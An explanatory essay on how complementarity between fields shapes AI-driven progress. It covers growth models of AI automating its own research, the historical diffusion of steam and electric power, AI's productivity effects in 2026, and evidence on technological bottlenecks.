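# Complementarity between fields in AI-driven progress: feedback loops, bottlenecks and the prospect of self-sustaining growth

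## Two kinds of complementarity and the growth terms

Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, as with cars and roads. Fields of research can be complements too. Biologists look at cells through microscopes that physicists designed, and AI companies train their systems on chips that took decades of work in optics and chemistry to develop. Those companies now also use AI for part of their AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. If this makes research on AI software (the algorithms and training methods, not the chips they run on) much faster, do other fields speed up too, or do they stay slow and hold AI back?

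People appeal to complementarity in support of both answers, and they mean different things by it.

Complements in production are inputs that a producer needs together. A shop with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes has 100 pairs to sell, and 900 more left shoes would not give it any more pairs. The scarce input limits output. Economists call an essential input that improves slowly a bottleneck or weak link. As an example for AI, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

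With innovational complementarity, by contrast, progress in one technology raises the return to research in another. For example, if a laboratory can test 10 new training algorithms a week on its chips, and one in 50 is an improvement, it finds an improvement every five weeks on average. Chips that run twice as fast let the same staff test 20 a week and find an improvement every two and a half weeks. Unlike extra left shoes, the better chips make knowledge grow faster. If some of the new algorithms then help engineers design the next chip, the two fields form a feedback loop.

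Both effects can occur in the same laboratory. If the staff can interpret only 12 test results a week, the faster chips lead to an improvement about every four weeks instead of every two and a half, because the researchers' attention is now the scarce input. Besides showing that one field helps another, we therefore need to ask how much a scarce input limits that help, which depends on how easily one input can replace another.

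### What happens when one input becomes abundant

The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, cost-minimising producers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero because people use them in equal numbers whatever their relative price.

The usual formula for output with two inputs takes σ to be constant. Let X be an input that AI makes abundant, Z an input that stays scarce, and a the weight on X, between 0 and 1. Output Y is then

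Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where ρ is zero, but it approaches Y = X^a · Z^(1−a) as σ approaches 1. With equal weights and Z fixed at 1, output varies with X as follows.

| X | Y when σ = 0.5 | Y when σ = 1 | Y when σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
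| Without limit | approaches 2 | grows without limit, as √X | grows without limit, roughly as X/4 |

At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in X at most doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, output depends almost entirely on the scarce input, Z. With X at 1,000, doubling X adds about 0.05% to output, while doubling Z nearly doubles it.

At σ = 1 output has no ceiling, but the scarce input still limits the gains from X, so each doubling of X raises output by only 41%. At σ = 2 the abundant input can produce output even if Z is zero, and once X is large, doubling it nearly doubles output. Output has a finite ceiling as X grows only when σ is below 1, where the inputs are complements. The same arithmetic limits what an economy gains when machines take over only some of its tasks.

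A case with σ = 0.5 can arise within AI development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a training process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, where AI helps to improve only one of them. If each part accounts for half the total cost, making one of them free halves the total, and further progress on that part can't reduce it any more. Progress on the part that AI can improve produces what they call a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

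### The ideas equation

The formula for σ describes output at a given moment. To say how fast a technology improves, growth economists use a separate equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and which most recent models of AI progress take as their starting point. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of the technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

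The exponent β stands for diminishing returns to research: how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ · A^(−β).

If β is zero, the same team produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, the team's growth rate halves every time the technology doubles, and if β is 2, it falls to a quarter. For any β above zero, percentage growth slows unless the research effort keeps growing. This roughly matches the historical record. Cunningham and colleagues, citing work by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, report that stable progress in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required ever more research.

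The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done on a technology makes it four times as good if r is 2, and 1.41 times as good if r is 0.5. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r equals λ/β, so it is high when ideas stay easy to find and researchers don't get in each other's way. r is also more practical than β because an analyst can estimate it from two growth rates. A technology that improves by 30% a year while research effort grows by 20% a year has an r of 1.5.

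### Why the same loop can fade or explode

So far L has come from outside the equation: universities and companies hire people. The picture changes once AI systems do the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord writes this as L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing hardware and A is now the efficiency of the software. Substituting it into the ideas equation gives

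dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

The technology now appears on the right-hand side for two reasons, which have opposite effects on growth. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies it by 2^(−β). Whether the growth rate rises or falls as A increases depends on which effect is larger, that is, on whether r is above or below 1.

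Take λ = 1 and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If β is 1.5, r is two-thirds and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Ten doublings take about 75 years. The loop is real, and every generation of software does help to build the next, but growth fades. (Fading refers to the percentage rate. The technology itself keeps rising, in this case with the square of time.)

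If β is exactly 1, the bigger workforce just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling takes a year, so growth is exponential. This is a knife-edge case, since any slight change in β makes growth faster or slower than exponential.

With β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last. Ten doublings take 3.3 years. The series of doubling times, 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 and so on, converges to about 3.4 years. In theory, the software doubles infinitely many times before then. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth because the curve climbs towards a vertical line that it never crosses.

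Cunningham and colleagues state the condition without relying on these particular exponents. They consider how much the speed of progress rises when the level of the technology rises by 1% and outside inputs, including human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. If the speed rises by less than 1%, growth fades; if it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential; and if it rises by more than 1%, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate keeps climbing without any growth in outside inputs. This response can change as a bottleneck starts to bind or an algorithm nears its natural limit, so an acceleration may not last. Their rough calculation puts today's loop below the 1% threshold, though it is getting stronger.

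Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. If a system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but Ord shows that continuing this pattern never reaches infinity at a finite date. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence for hyperbolic growth in particular. He also stresses that the borders between types of growth are sharp compared with the available measurements. Growth eventually fades if the exponent on A is 0.999 and reaches infinity if it is 1.001, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart.

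The equation so far describes a single technology feeding back on itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend it to many sectors, where research in one raises the productivity of research in others.

### Good's argument and the infinity in the equations

The idea that self-improvement must lead to an explosion predates all of these models. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

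Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". His premises establish a feedback loop in which a better machine can build a better machine, but not how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down even though each generation is better than the last, as in the case above with r at two-thirds. A bottleneck can have the same effect, for instance if every new design needs experiments on computing hardware that the machine can't produce just by thinking. Cunningham and colleagues make both objections, which apply even when AI does all of the research.

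In a toy model from 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Ord recounts, AI does all the work of making chips faster. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months, and all the rest before four years are up. This explosion happens only because the model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, so β is zero. Real chip progress has required growing amounts of both labour and capital.

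The equations show that the outcome Good predicted is not certain, but his prediction could still be right. The equation with L = C·A tracks efficiency, or how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run, and leaves out any gain in how intelligent each worker is. Ord therefore calls its runaway case a labour explosion and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Good was writing about intelligence, which has no agreed numerical scale.

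Ord says he is not sure that any researcher in the field believes in a literal infinity. When a model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the sensible reading is that the model must fail before then. Exponential curves have a milder form of the same problem. They describe the growth of bacteria in a dish very well until the food runs out. A hyperbolic curve could likewise fit AI progress across several orders of magnitude, then stop fitting as software approaches the best that a given type of chip or neural network allows.

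Time is another obstacle to infinite growth. The equations treat feedback as continuous, but developers must design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the duration of one full pass around the loop the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, even a few seconds, only finitely many passes fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could keep accelerating for a long time, but it could not reach infinity.

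Some infinities would be harmless anyway. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures would become infinite, but that would only mean it was 100% reliable at that task.

Progress can also be disruptive without being hyperbolic, or even accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made AI research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring advances that would otherwise have taken a decade.

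## How general-purpose technologies speed up invention elsewhere

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many industries use it, it keeps improving for decades, and it prompts further invention in the industries that use it. The usual examples are steam engines, electric motors and computers. A better loom, by contrast, makes cloth cheaper but does little for farming or banking. General-purpose technologies offer the best historical evidence on innovational complementarity, including how long progress in one field takes to reach others.

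Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out the standard model in *General Purpose Technologies*, which a journal published in 1995. They point out that each of these technologies performs one generic function. Steam engines and electric motors turn a shaft continuously, and semiconductors carry out binary logic. Few people could have guessed how many tasks could be done with these functions, such as sewing with a rotating shaft or using binary logic to control the mix of fuel and air in a car engine.

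### A loop between supplier and users

The model has one supplier of the general technology, say a motor maker, and many industries that use it. Each industry chooses how far to develop its own technology, T, so as to maximise

B(p, q, T) − K(T),

where p is the price of a motor, q is its quality, B is the industry's profit before research costs, and K is the cost of the research that gets its technology to T. The central assumption is that a better motor raises the payoff to the user's own research (in symbols, ∂²B/∂q∂T > 0). A factory owner gains more from rearranging the machines, for example, if motors are small enough to fit one to each machine. When q rises, users therefore do more research.

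The motor maker chooses q to maximise

(p − m) · D(p, q, T) − S(q),

where m is the cost of making one motor, D is the number of motors that all the industries together buy, and S is the cost of research on motors. Factories with better layouts buy more motors, and better motors attract industries that had no use for the old ones. One improvement in the design benefits every motor the company sells, so a bigger market makes research on motors more profitable, and quality rises again.

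This is a feedback loop, but in the model its effect is limited. If an outside discovery improves motors, the two sides respond to each other's progress in ever smaller steps until both technologies settle at a new, higher level. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect the complementarity to be strongest early on and to weaken as the technology ages. Eventually the technology reaches steep diminishing returns and another replaces it.

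### Too little, too late

Separate firms make poor use of this loop because each ignores what its research is worth to the others. Suppose, for example, that a motor maker pays q²/2 for an amount q of research, and a factory owner pays T²/2 for an amount T. Together they produce a gain of q + T + ½qT, which they split equally. The term ½qT is the complementarity. If each firm counts only its own half of the gain, the motor maker's best choice is q = ½ + ¼T and the factory owner's is T = ½ + ¼q, so both choose two-thirds. If they counted the whole gain, they would choose q = 1 + ½T and T = 1 + ½q, so both would choose 2.

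Splitting the gain reduces innovation by two-thirds, because each firm also innovates less when the other does. Without this complementarity, the two outcomes would be ½ and 1, so innovation would fall by only half.

Each firm would net 1 instead of five-ninths if both went to 2. But if the factory owner went to 2, the motor maker could stop at 1 and net 1.5. Only a binding contract would help, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg doubt that such contracts are often enforceable.

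Changing the price of motors doesn't solve the problem either. If motors sell for what they cost to make, factory owners face the right price, but the motor maker earns nothing from improving them. Any higher price rewards the motor maker but weakens the factory owners' reason to invent. If the motor maker could charge each factory owner exactly what a motor was worth to them, it would have the full incentive to innovate, but the factory owners would have no incentive to invent.

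The user industries also affect one another. When carmakers buy more chips, they help pay for research that also improves chips for hospitals, but they don't consider that benefit when deciding how many to buy. A large and demanding buyer can partly make up for this. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention the US Defense Department, which bought advanced electronics in the 1950s and 1960s and bore part of the risk, and the 19th-century railways, whose need for strong rails encouraged better steel.

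The "too late" part comes from a version of the model in which the two sides take turns, each developing its next product after seeing the other's latest one. The harder it is to forecast what the other side will do, the less each side innovates each turn, and the lower the level at which both settle. The paper's example is Intel's 586 processor, then expected in late 1992. Computer makers who knew its likely speed could start designing machines early, but could not finish until they had tested the chip. The more each side tells the other in advance, the shorter the loop's generation time.

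### Why output can stall first

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model only the supplier and its users. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model growth in a whole economy where new general-purpose technologies arrive one after another. A new technology has little effect until enough complementary inputs exist, such as machines that suit an electric motor. In the first phase, the economy diverts resources from making goods to developing those inputs, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth takes off in the second phase, once enough inputs are available.

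Industries don't all adopt a new technology at once, though. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, the same two economists assume that industries adopt it one by one. In their model, each adoption brings a stall and then a recovery, and a spell of sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence.

The theory predicts a delay but gives no number of years, and the delays in the two best-documented cases were very long.

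### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800 British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines, and steam did not match water power until 1830. By 1870 steam supplied about 90% of the total.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how many percentage points a year steam added to the growth of British labour productivity (output per worker).

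| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Between 1800 and 1830, steam raised British output per worker by well under 1% in total. In the 20 years after 1850 it added nearly 8%. Two-thirds of that came from railways, an application that hardly existed before the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830.

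For decades steam power was too expensive. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Much of the fall came from high-pressure engines, which burned less than half as much coal as Watt's design for the same work. Engineers in Cornwall used them early in the 19th century because coal was very expensive there, but textile mills had to wait for better boilers. The Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s, and after 1850 physicists' work on the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel.

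So steam engines, which were supposed to drive progress elsewhere, were themselves waiting for progress in boiler-making.

Crafts's method counts the extra engines and the falling cost of steam power. It leaves out the inventions that steam made possible in other industries, which is the effect Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe. He argues that this omission matters little for the years before 1850, because inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. It matters more later, since the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and may have helped manufacturers work on a larger scale and cluster together. Including such effects would probably increase the estimate of steam's contribution without shifting that contribution to an earlier date.

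The working paper puts the delay between Watt's engine and the main boost to productivity at about 80 years, while the published article (Crafts, 2004) gives about 100. Both estimates fit the peak period, 1850 to 1870.

### Factory electrification

Electric motors took about half as long. According to Devine (1983), factories first used them around 1884. At the turn of the century they still accounted for less than 5% of the power capacity in US manufacturing, and steam engines drove most machinery. The electric share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

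Productivity responded late but very strongly. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year in US manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 TFP grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A speed-up across such different industries must have had a common cause, and electrification is an obvious candidate.

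Several other changes had to come first. Electricity was expensive until large power stations and regional networks replaced factories' own small generators, and its real price fell substantially only after 1914–1917. Building these networks also required legal and political change, because utilities first had to escape most regulation by individual towns.

Factories also had to change. Steam-powered plants carried power from a central engine to the machines through overhead shafts and belts, which limited where machines could stand. At first, many owners added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings that no longer had to support heavy shafts, and could alter one department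 without stopping the rest. But it made no sense to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked, so many companies switched when they built new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s.

David and Wright don't think electricity explains the whole surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had reason to use workers more efficiently, and they could hire a growing number of high-school graduates, who learned new routines quickly. British factories electrified even faster than American ones after the First World War, yet British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. That was still three times the pre-war rate. The comparison suggests that a general-purpose technology can bring a broad acceleration, but that the size of the acceleration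 depends heavily on other conditions in the country.

Economists became interested in this history because of computers. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, asked why productivity growth had faded just as microelectronics was advancing so fast. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compare the eras of electrification and information technology and find that productivity growth slowed in both, more so in the second. Crafts takes the puzzle less seriously. In his view, people had expected too much too soon. He estimates that computers, software and telecoms equipment were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

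### The productivity J-curve

Part of the early stall in productivity may be a measurement error. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that productivity statistics are too low while companies are adopting a general-purpose technology and too high afterwards. Adopting one takes a lot of work on new procedures, training and custom software. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but miss much of what it produces, because know-how inside a company has no market price.

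Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to reorganising the business around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the company has built up valuable know-how. When the ten return to production, the company makes 115 units, and measured productivity rises by 28%. The rise looks like pure technical progress because nobody recorded the know-how as capital, but part of it is the return on an earlier investment. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

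The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A company whose ten workers spent the year on a useless reorganisation would show the same 10% drop. David and Wright make a similar point about historical parallels, arguing that electrification shows that disappointment in a technology can be premature, but not that a surge must follow.

### AI and the productivity figures of 2026

US productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the decade before. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At 2.2% a year, output per hour would double in about 32 years, and at 1.5% it would take about 47. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity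 up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The quarterly productivity figure was higher, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but single quarters are unreliable. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that the government has since raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, so the productivity figure will probably rise too. Revisions also change the long averages. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its count of hours worked, which was a main reason average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

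Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, guesses that AI has raised productivity by about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Feng (2026) reports his remarks in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Furman estimates that productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period. At the old rate of 1.5%, it would now be about 4% lower, so AI would account for a little over a tenth of the difference.

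Other evidence also points to a small effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. An analysis from The Economist, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, suggests two possible causes. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming, and temporary employment has fallen sharply. Both changes raise average output per hour without making any worker more productive.

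The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation, because productivity growth slowed while the use of AI was spreading. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, and companies have been investing heavily. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes this effect, and the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds that TFP growth has been relatively modest in recent years. Ilian Mihov, an INSEAD economist whom Feng also interviewed, calculates that this growth turned negative in 2026. The J-curve predicts falling TFP early in adoption, but we would also see this if AI were having very little effect.

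Comparing industries is more informative, since they differ in how much they use AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the overall change in productivity. A few industries account for most of the gains since 2022, whereas in the 1920s nearly every branch of manufacturing sped up together. This concentration suggests that AI is still in an early phase.

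Furman's description of businesses fits this reading. Most companies, he says, have yet to adopt AI on a significant scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have seen no gains so far, which puts them on the falling part of the J-curve. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and become much more productive. He expects the others to follow and productivity growth to reach about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect most sectors to wait another two years for notable gains.

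### Whether AI fits the pattern

Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to have all the features of a general-purpose technology. It is spreading widely, it keeps improving, and it has already led to related inventions such as coding assistants. By one estimate, 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Electric motors spread more slowly, but the figures for motors measure how much of a factory's machinery they drove, while the AI figures include workers who asked a chatbot a single question. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

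AI also differs from steam engines and electric motors in that it can do research itself. This has a partial precedent in hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches in 1957 called "the invention of a method of inventing" because it gave breeders a way to develop better varieties for one region after another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who quote him, note that a better general technology could lower K, the users' cost of research. They leave this out, saying it wouldn't alter their analysis, and that seems right for their purposes. If AI makes research cheaper for a drug company, the company has another reason to do more of it, which strengthens the loop between supplier and users without changing how it works.

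AI does change the loop by lowering S, the supplier's own cost of research. A good electric motor does little to help engineers design the next one. Motor makers improved their product because customers bought more of it, so progress depended on how quickly customers changed their factories. AI developers can use today's system to help build its successor, without waiting for any other industry. Computers are a partial precedent, because engineers have long used them to design chips, but people still did most of the thinking. If AI takes over much of that thinking too, its progress could come to depend less on sales to the rest of the economy and more on the loop within AI research, which may fade or accelerate.

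Steam and electricity are therefore poor guides to how fast AI itself will improve, but they are more useful for judging how soon other industries will benefit from it. AI may shorten some of the delays, because it can write custom software and help to redesign procedures. But faster research would have done little to speed up adoption by many factory owners in 1910, who already knew about electric motors and were waiting for cheap power from a regional network or for an old plant to wear out.

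## How fields depend on one another's inventions

The factory owners waiting for cheap electricity in 1910 couldn't build a regional power network themselves, but utility companies could, and thousands of waiting customers gave them a reason to. An obstacle that holds back many people is often profitable to remove, so a bottleneck can help bring about its own removal. If this always happened quickly, fields that lagged behind AI software would soon catch up, and bottlenecks would cause only short delays.

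### How an imbalance attracts inventors

In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Rosenberg (1969) argued that the desire for profit can't explain why inventors work on one problem and not another, because a dollar saved on coal is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. He thought most inventors start from the process they already run and work on whatever limits it most. When a process has several connected steps, speeding up one makes it obvious which step now limits the whole process. Rosenberg called such imbalances between steps focusing devices.

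His most familiar example is the English cotton industry. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn than spinners could supply. Inventors then mechanised spinning, which made yarn plentiful. Weaving was now too slow, until Edmund Cartwright patented his power loom in 1785, half a century after Kay's shuttle.

Machine tools changed much faster. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the engineer Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a lathe with a cutting tool made of a new alloy, high-speed steel. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous limit for heavy cuts had been about 20. Ordinary lathes were too slow and too weak to use the new tools at full speed, and within about ten years manufacturers had redesigned nearly every part of them. Sometimes the cutting tool was the limit instead. The engineer A. L. De Leeuw found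 that the cutters on milling machines failed before the machines reached full power, and a new cutter design removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

The redesigned machines were also better than high-speed steel required. To vary the cutting speed, for example, engineers replaced a crude system of pulleys with gears that the operator could change with a lever. The heavier, faster machines then found new uses. A small obstacle can lead to a large invention, since the size of a discovery doesn't depend on the size of the problem that prompted it.

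A problem in one field may also lead to an invention in another. During the Crimean War, Henry Bessemer designed a powerful new gun and concluded that it would be unsafe to fire if made of cast iron. His search for a stronger metal led to the Bessemer process for making steel, which had many uses besides guns. James Watt's steam engine also depended on another field, because it became commercially practical only when John Wilkinson's boring mill could make a sufficiently accurate cylinder.

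The historian Thomas Hughes called the lagging part of a technical system a reverse salient, after a stretch of a military front that has fallen behind the advancing line. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes 1991) gives the example of the ship's compass. Magnetic compasses worked well on wooden ships, but shipbuilders then introduced iron hulls and electric motors, whose magnetic fields disturbed the needle. Naval guns were also gaining range, which magnified the effect of any compass error. Progress in the rest of the ship had made an unchanged compass inadequate. Arms-race spending funded research on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which uses the earth's rotation instead of its magnetic field.

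Hughes thought that opportunities for invention disappear once a system is in balance but keep appearing as long as people improve its parts. If so, rapid progress in AI software should create more bottlenecks elsewhere and more reasons to work on them.

### What it takes to remove a bottleneck

In Rosenberg's successful cases, people could see the problem and expected a reward for solving it, and a solution was within reach of the technology of the time. Bottlenecks can last when any of these conditions is missing.

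A factory engineer who noticed a weak machine part might be able to design a better one, but most farmers had no training in soil chemistry or genetics and couldn't tell what was limiting their crops. Many agricultural problems therefore went unsolved until there were specialised colleges and professions to work on them.

The reward for an invention is clearest when a market already exists. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way to make substitutes from nitrogen in the air. The substitutes were sure to find buyers. Rewards are weaker when most of the benefit goes to other companies, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of motor makers and factories.

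Sometimes a problem has no practical solution. In the 16th century, armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making thicker armour. The Duke of Guise's armour of 1588 weighed more than 100 pounds even without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. In other cases, engineers have to replace the whole system. Thomas Edison's direct-current networks couldn't carry electricity cheaply over long distances, and improving them helped only a little, so engineers switched to alternating current.

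For AI, the first two conditions look fairly easy to meet. If an AI company's software outpaces its chips, its engineers will notice, and the company will pay for better chips. It is much less certain that a solution will be within reach, although AI systems that are good at research could make more solutions feasible.

Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. They are also a biased sample, since histories of invention mostly record problems that somebody solved. To find out how much bottlenecks slow growth, we need data that include the industries where nobody found a solution.

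### Uneven progress and the productivity slowdown

The most ambitious attempt is by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*. They ask why US productivity has grown very little since the mid-2000s, even though the number of patents granted each year rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010. Electronics and information technology accounted for about 87,000 of that increase. They argue that progress was too uneven. Cars, for example, gained better software and sensors, but a mass-market electric car also needed a better battery. The 1997 Toyota Prius still relied mainly on its petrol engine. Lithium-ion batteries later made fully electric cars practical and, because they were so light for the energy they held, also helped make drones possible.

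In the model, the rate φ at which an industry innovates depends on the technology of its suppliers:

φ = H(Σ αⱼ · h(Aⱼ)),

where Aⱼ is the level of supplier j's technology, αⱼ is that supplier's share of the industry's costs, and h and H are increasing functions. What matters is the shape of h. Suppose that it is a square root and that an industry buys equally from two suppliers. If both are at level 4, the sum is 2. If one is at level 1 and the other at level 7, the average level is the same, but the sum falls to 1.82 and innovation slows. If h curved upwards instead, the most advanced supplier would count for more and unevenness would help.

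Acemoglu and his co-authors call suppliers' innovations complements whenever unevenness among them slows innovation. This is a weaker condition than an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Even when σ is 2, the standard formula for output with equal weights gives 4 for inputs of 4 and 4, but only 3.3 for inputs of 1 and 7. So even if unevenness slows innovation, a lagging supplier doesn't necessarily cap progress, and in this model an advance by any supplier always helps.

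To test the idea, the three economists used data on 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, and on 42 other industries from 1987. Government tables show how much each industry buys from every other. For each five-year period, they calculated the average and variance of total factor productivity (TFP) growth among each industry's suppliers, giving more weight to suppliers on which the industry spent more. The variance measures how unevenly the suppliers progressed. The economists then estimated how the industry's own TFP growth varied with the average and with the variance.

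An industry's TFP grew faster when its suppliers' average TFP growth was higher, and slower when that growth was more uneven across suppliers. For an industry that buys equally from two suppliers, the baseline estimate implies that TFP grows by 0.74 percentage points more over five years if both suppliers' TFP grows by 10% than if one's grows by 20% and the other's doesn't grow at all. Doubling the variance in supplier growth from its typical level is associated with a loss of about 0.9 points of TFP growth over five years, about half the 1.8% growth of the average manufacturing industry over such a period. The estimates also imply that an extra point of growth at a supplier ten points behind the average adds about 45% more to the industry's TFP growth than an extra point at a supplier ten points ahead.

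A correlation like this could arise because the same shock hit an industry and its suppliers together. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of suppliers' progress that they could predict from the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. The estimate hardly changed, though these predictions were rather weak. They also found that future unevenness among an industry's suppliers did not go with slow growth today, which would have suggested that something else was responsible for the correlation. When they left out computers and electronics, the estimated effect of unevenness was larger but much less precise.

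Productivity is only an indirect measure of invention, so Acemoglu and his co-authors also looked at patents. They counted the other fields that a technical field's patents cite as its suppliers. When patenting grew more unevenly among a field's suppliers, it grew more slowly in the field itself. An increase of one standard deviation in unevenness was associated with a drop in the growth of patenting equal to nearly half its average. A similar comparison between companies gave an even larger drop. But the result for fields depends heavily on computing, since without the broad class of patents that includes computers, the estimate shrinks by about nine-tenths and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers reply that computing is the best example of the imbalance they have in mind. That is fair, but there is little sign of the same pattern in other fields' patents.

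The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, as computers, storage devices and semiconductors pulled ahead. Slower industries such as pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and electronic connectors became the main bottlenecks. Makers of surgical instruments, petrol engines and industrial valves were among the large industries that suffered most from uneven progress across their suppliers.

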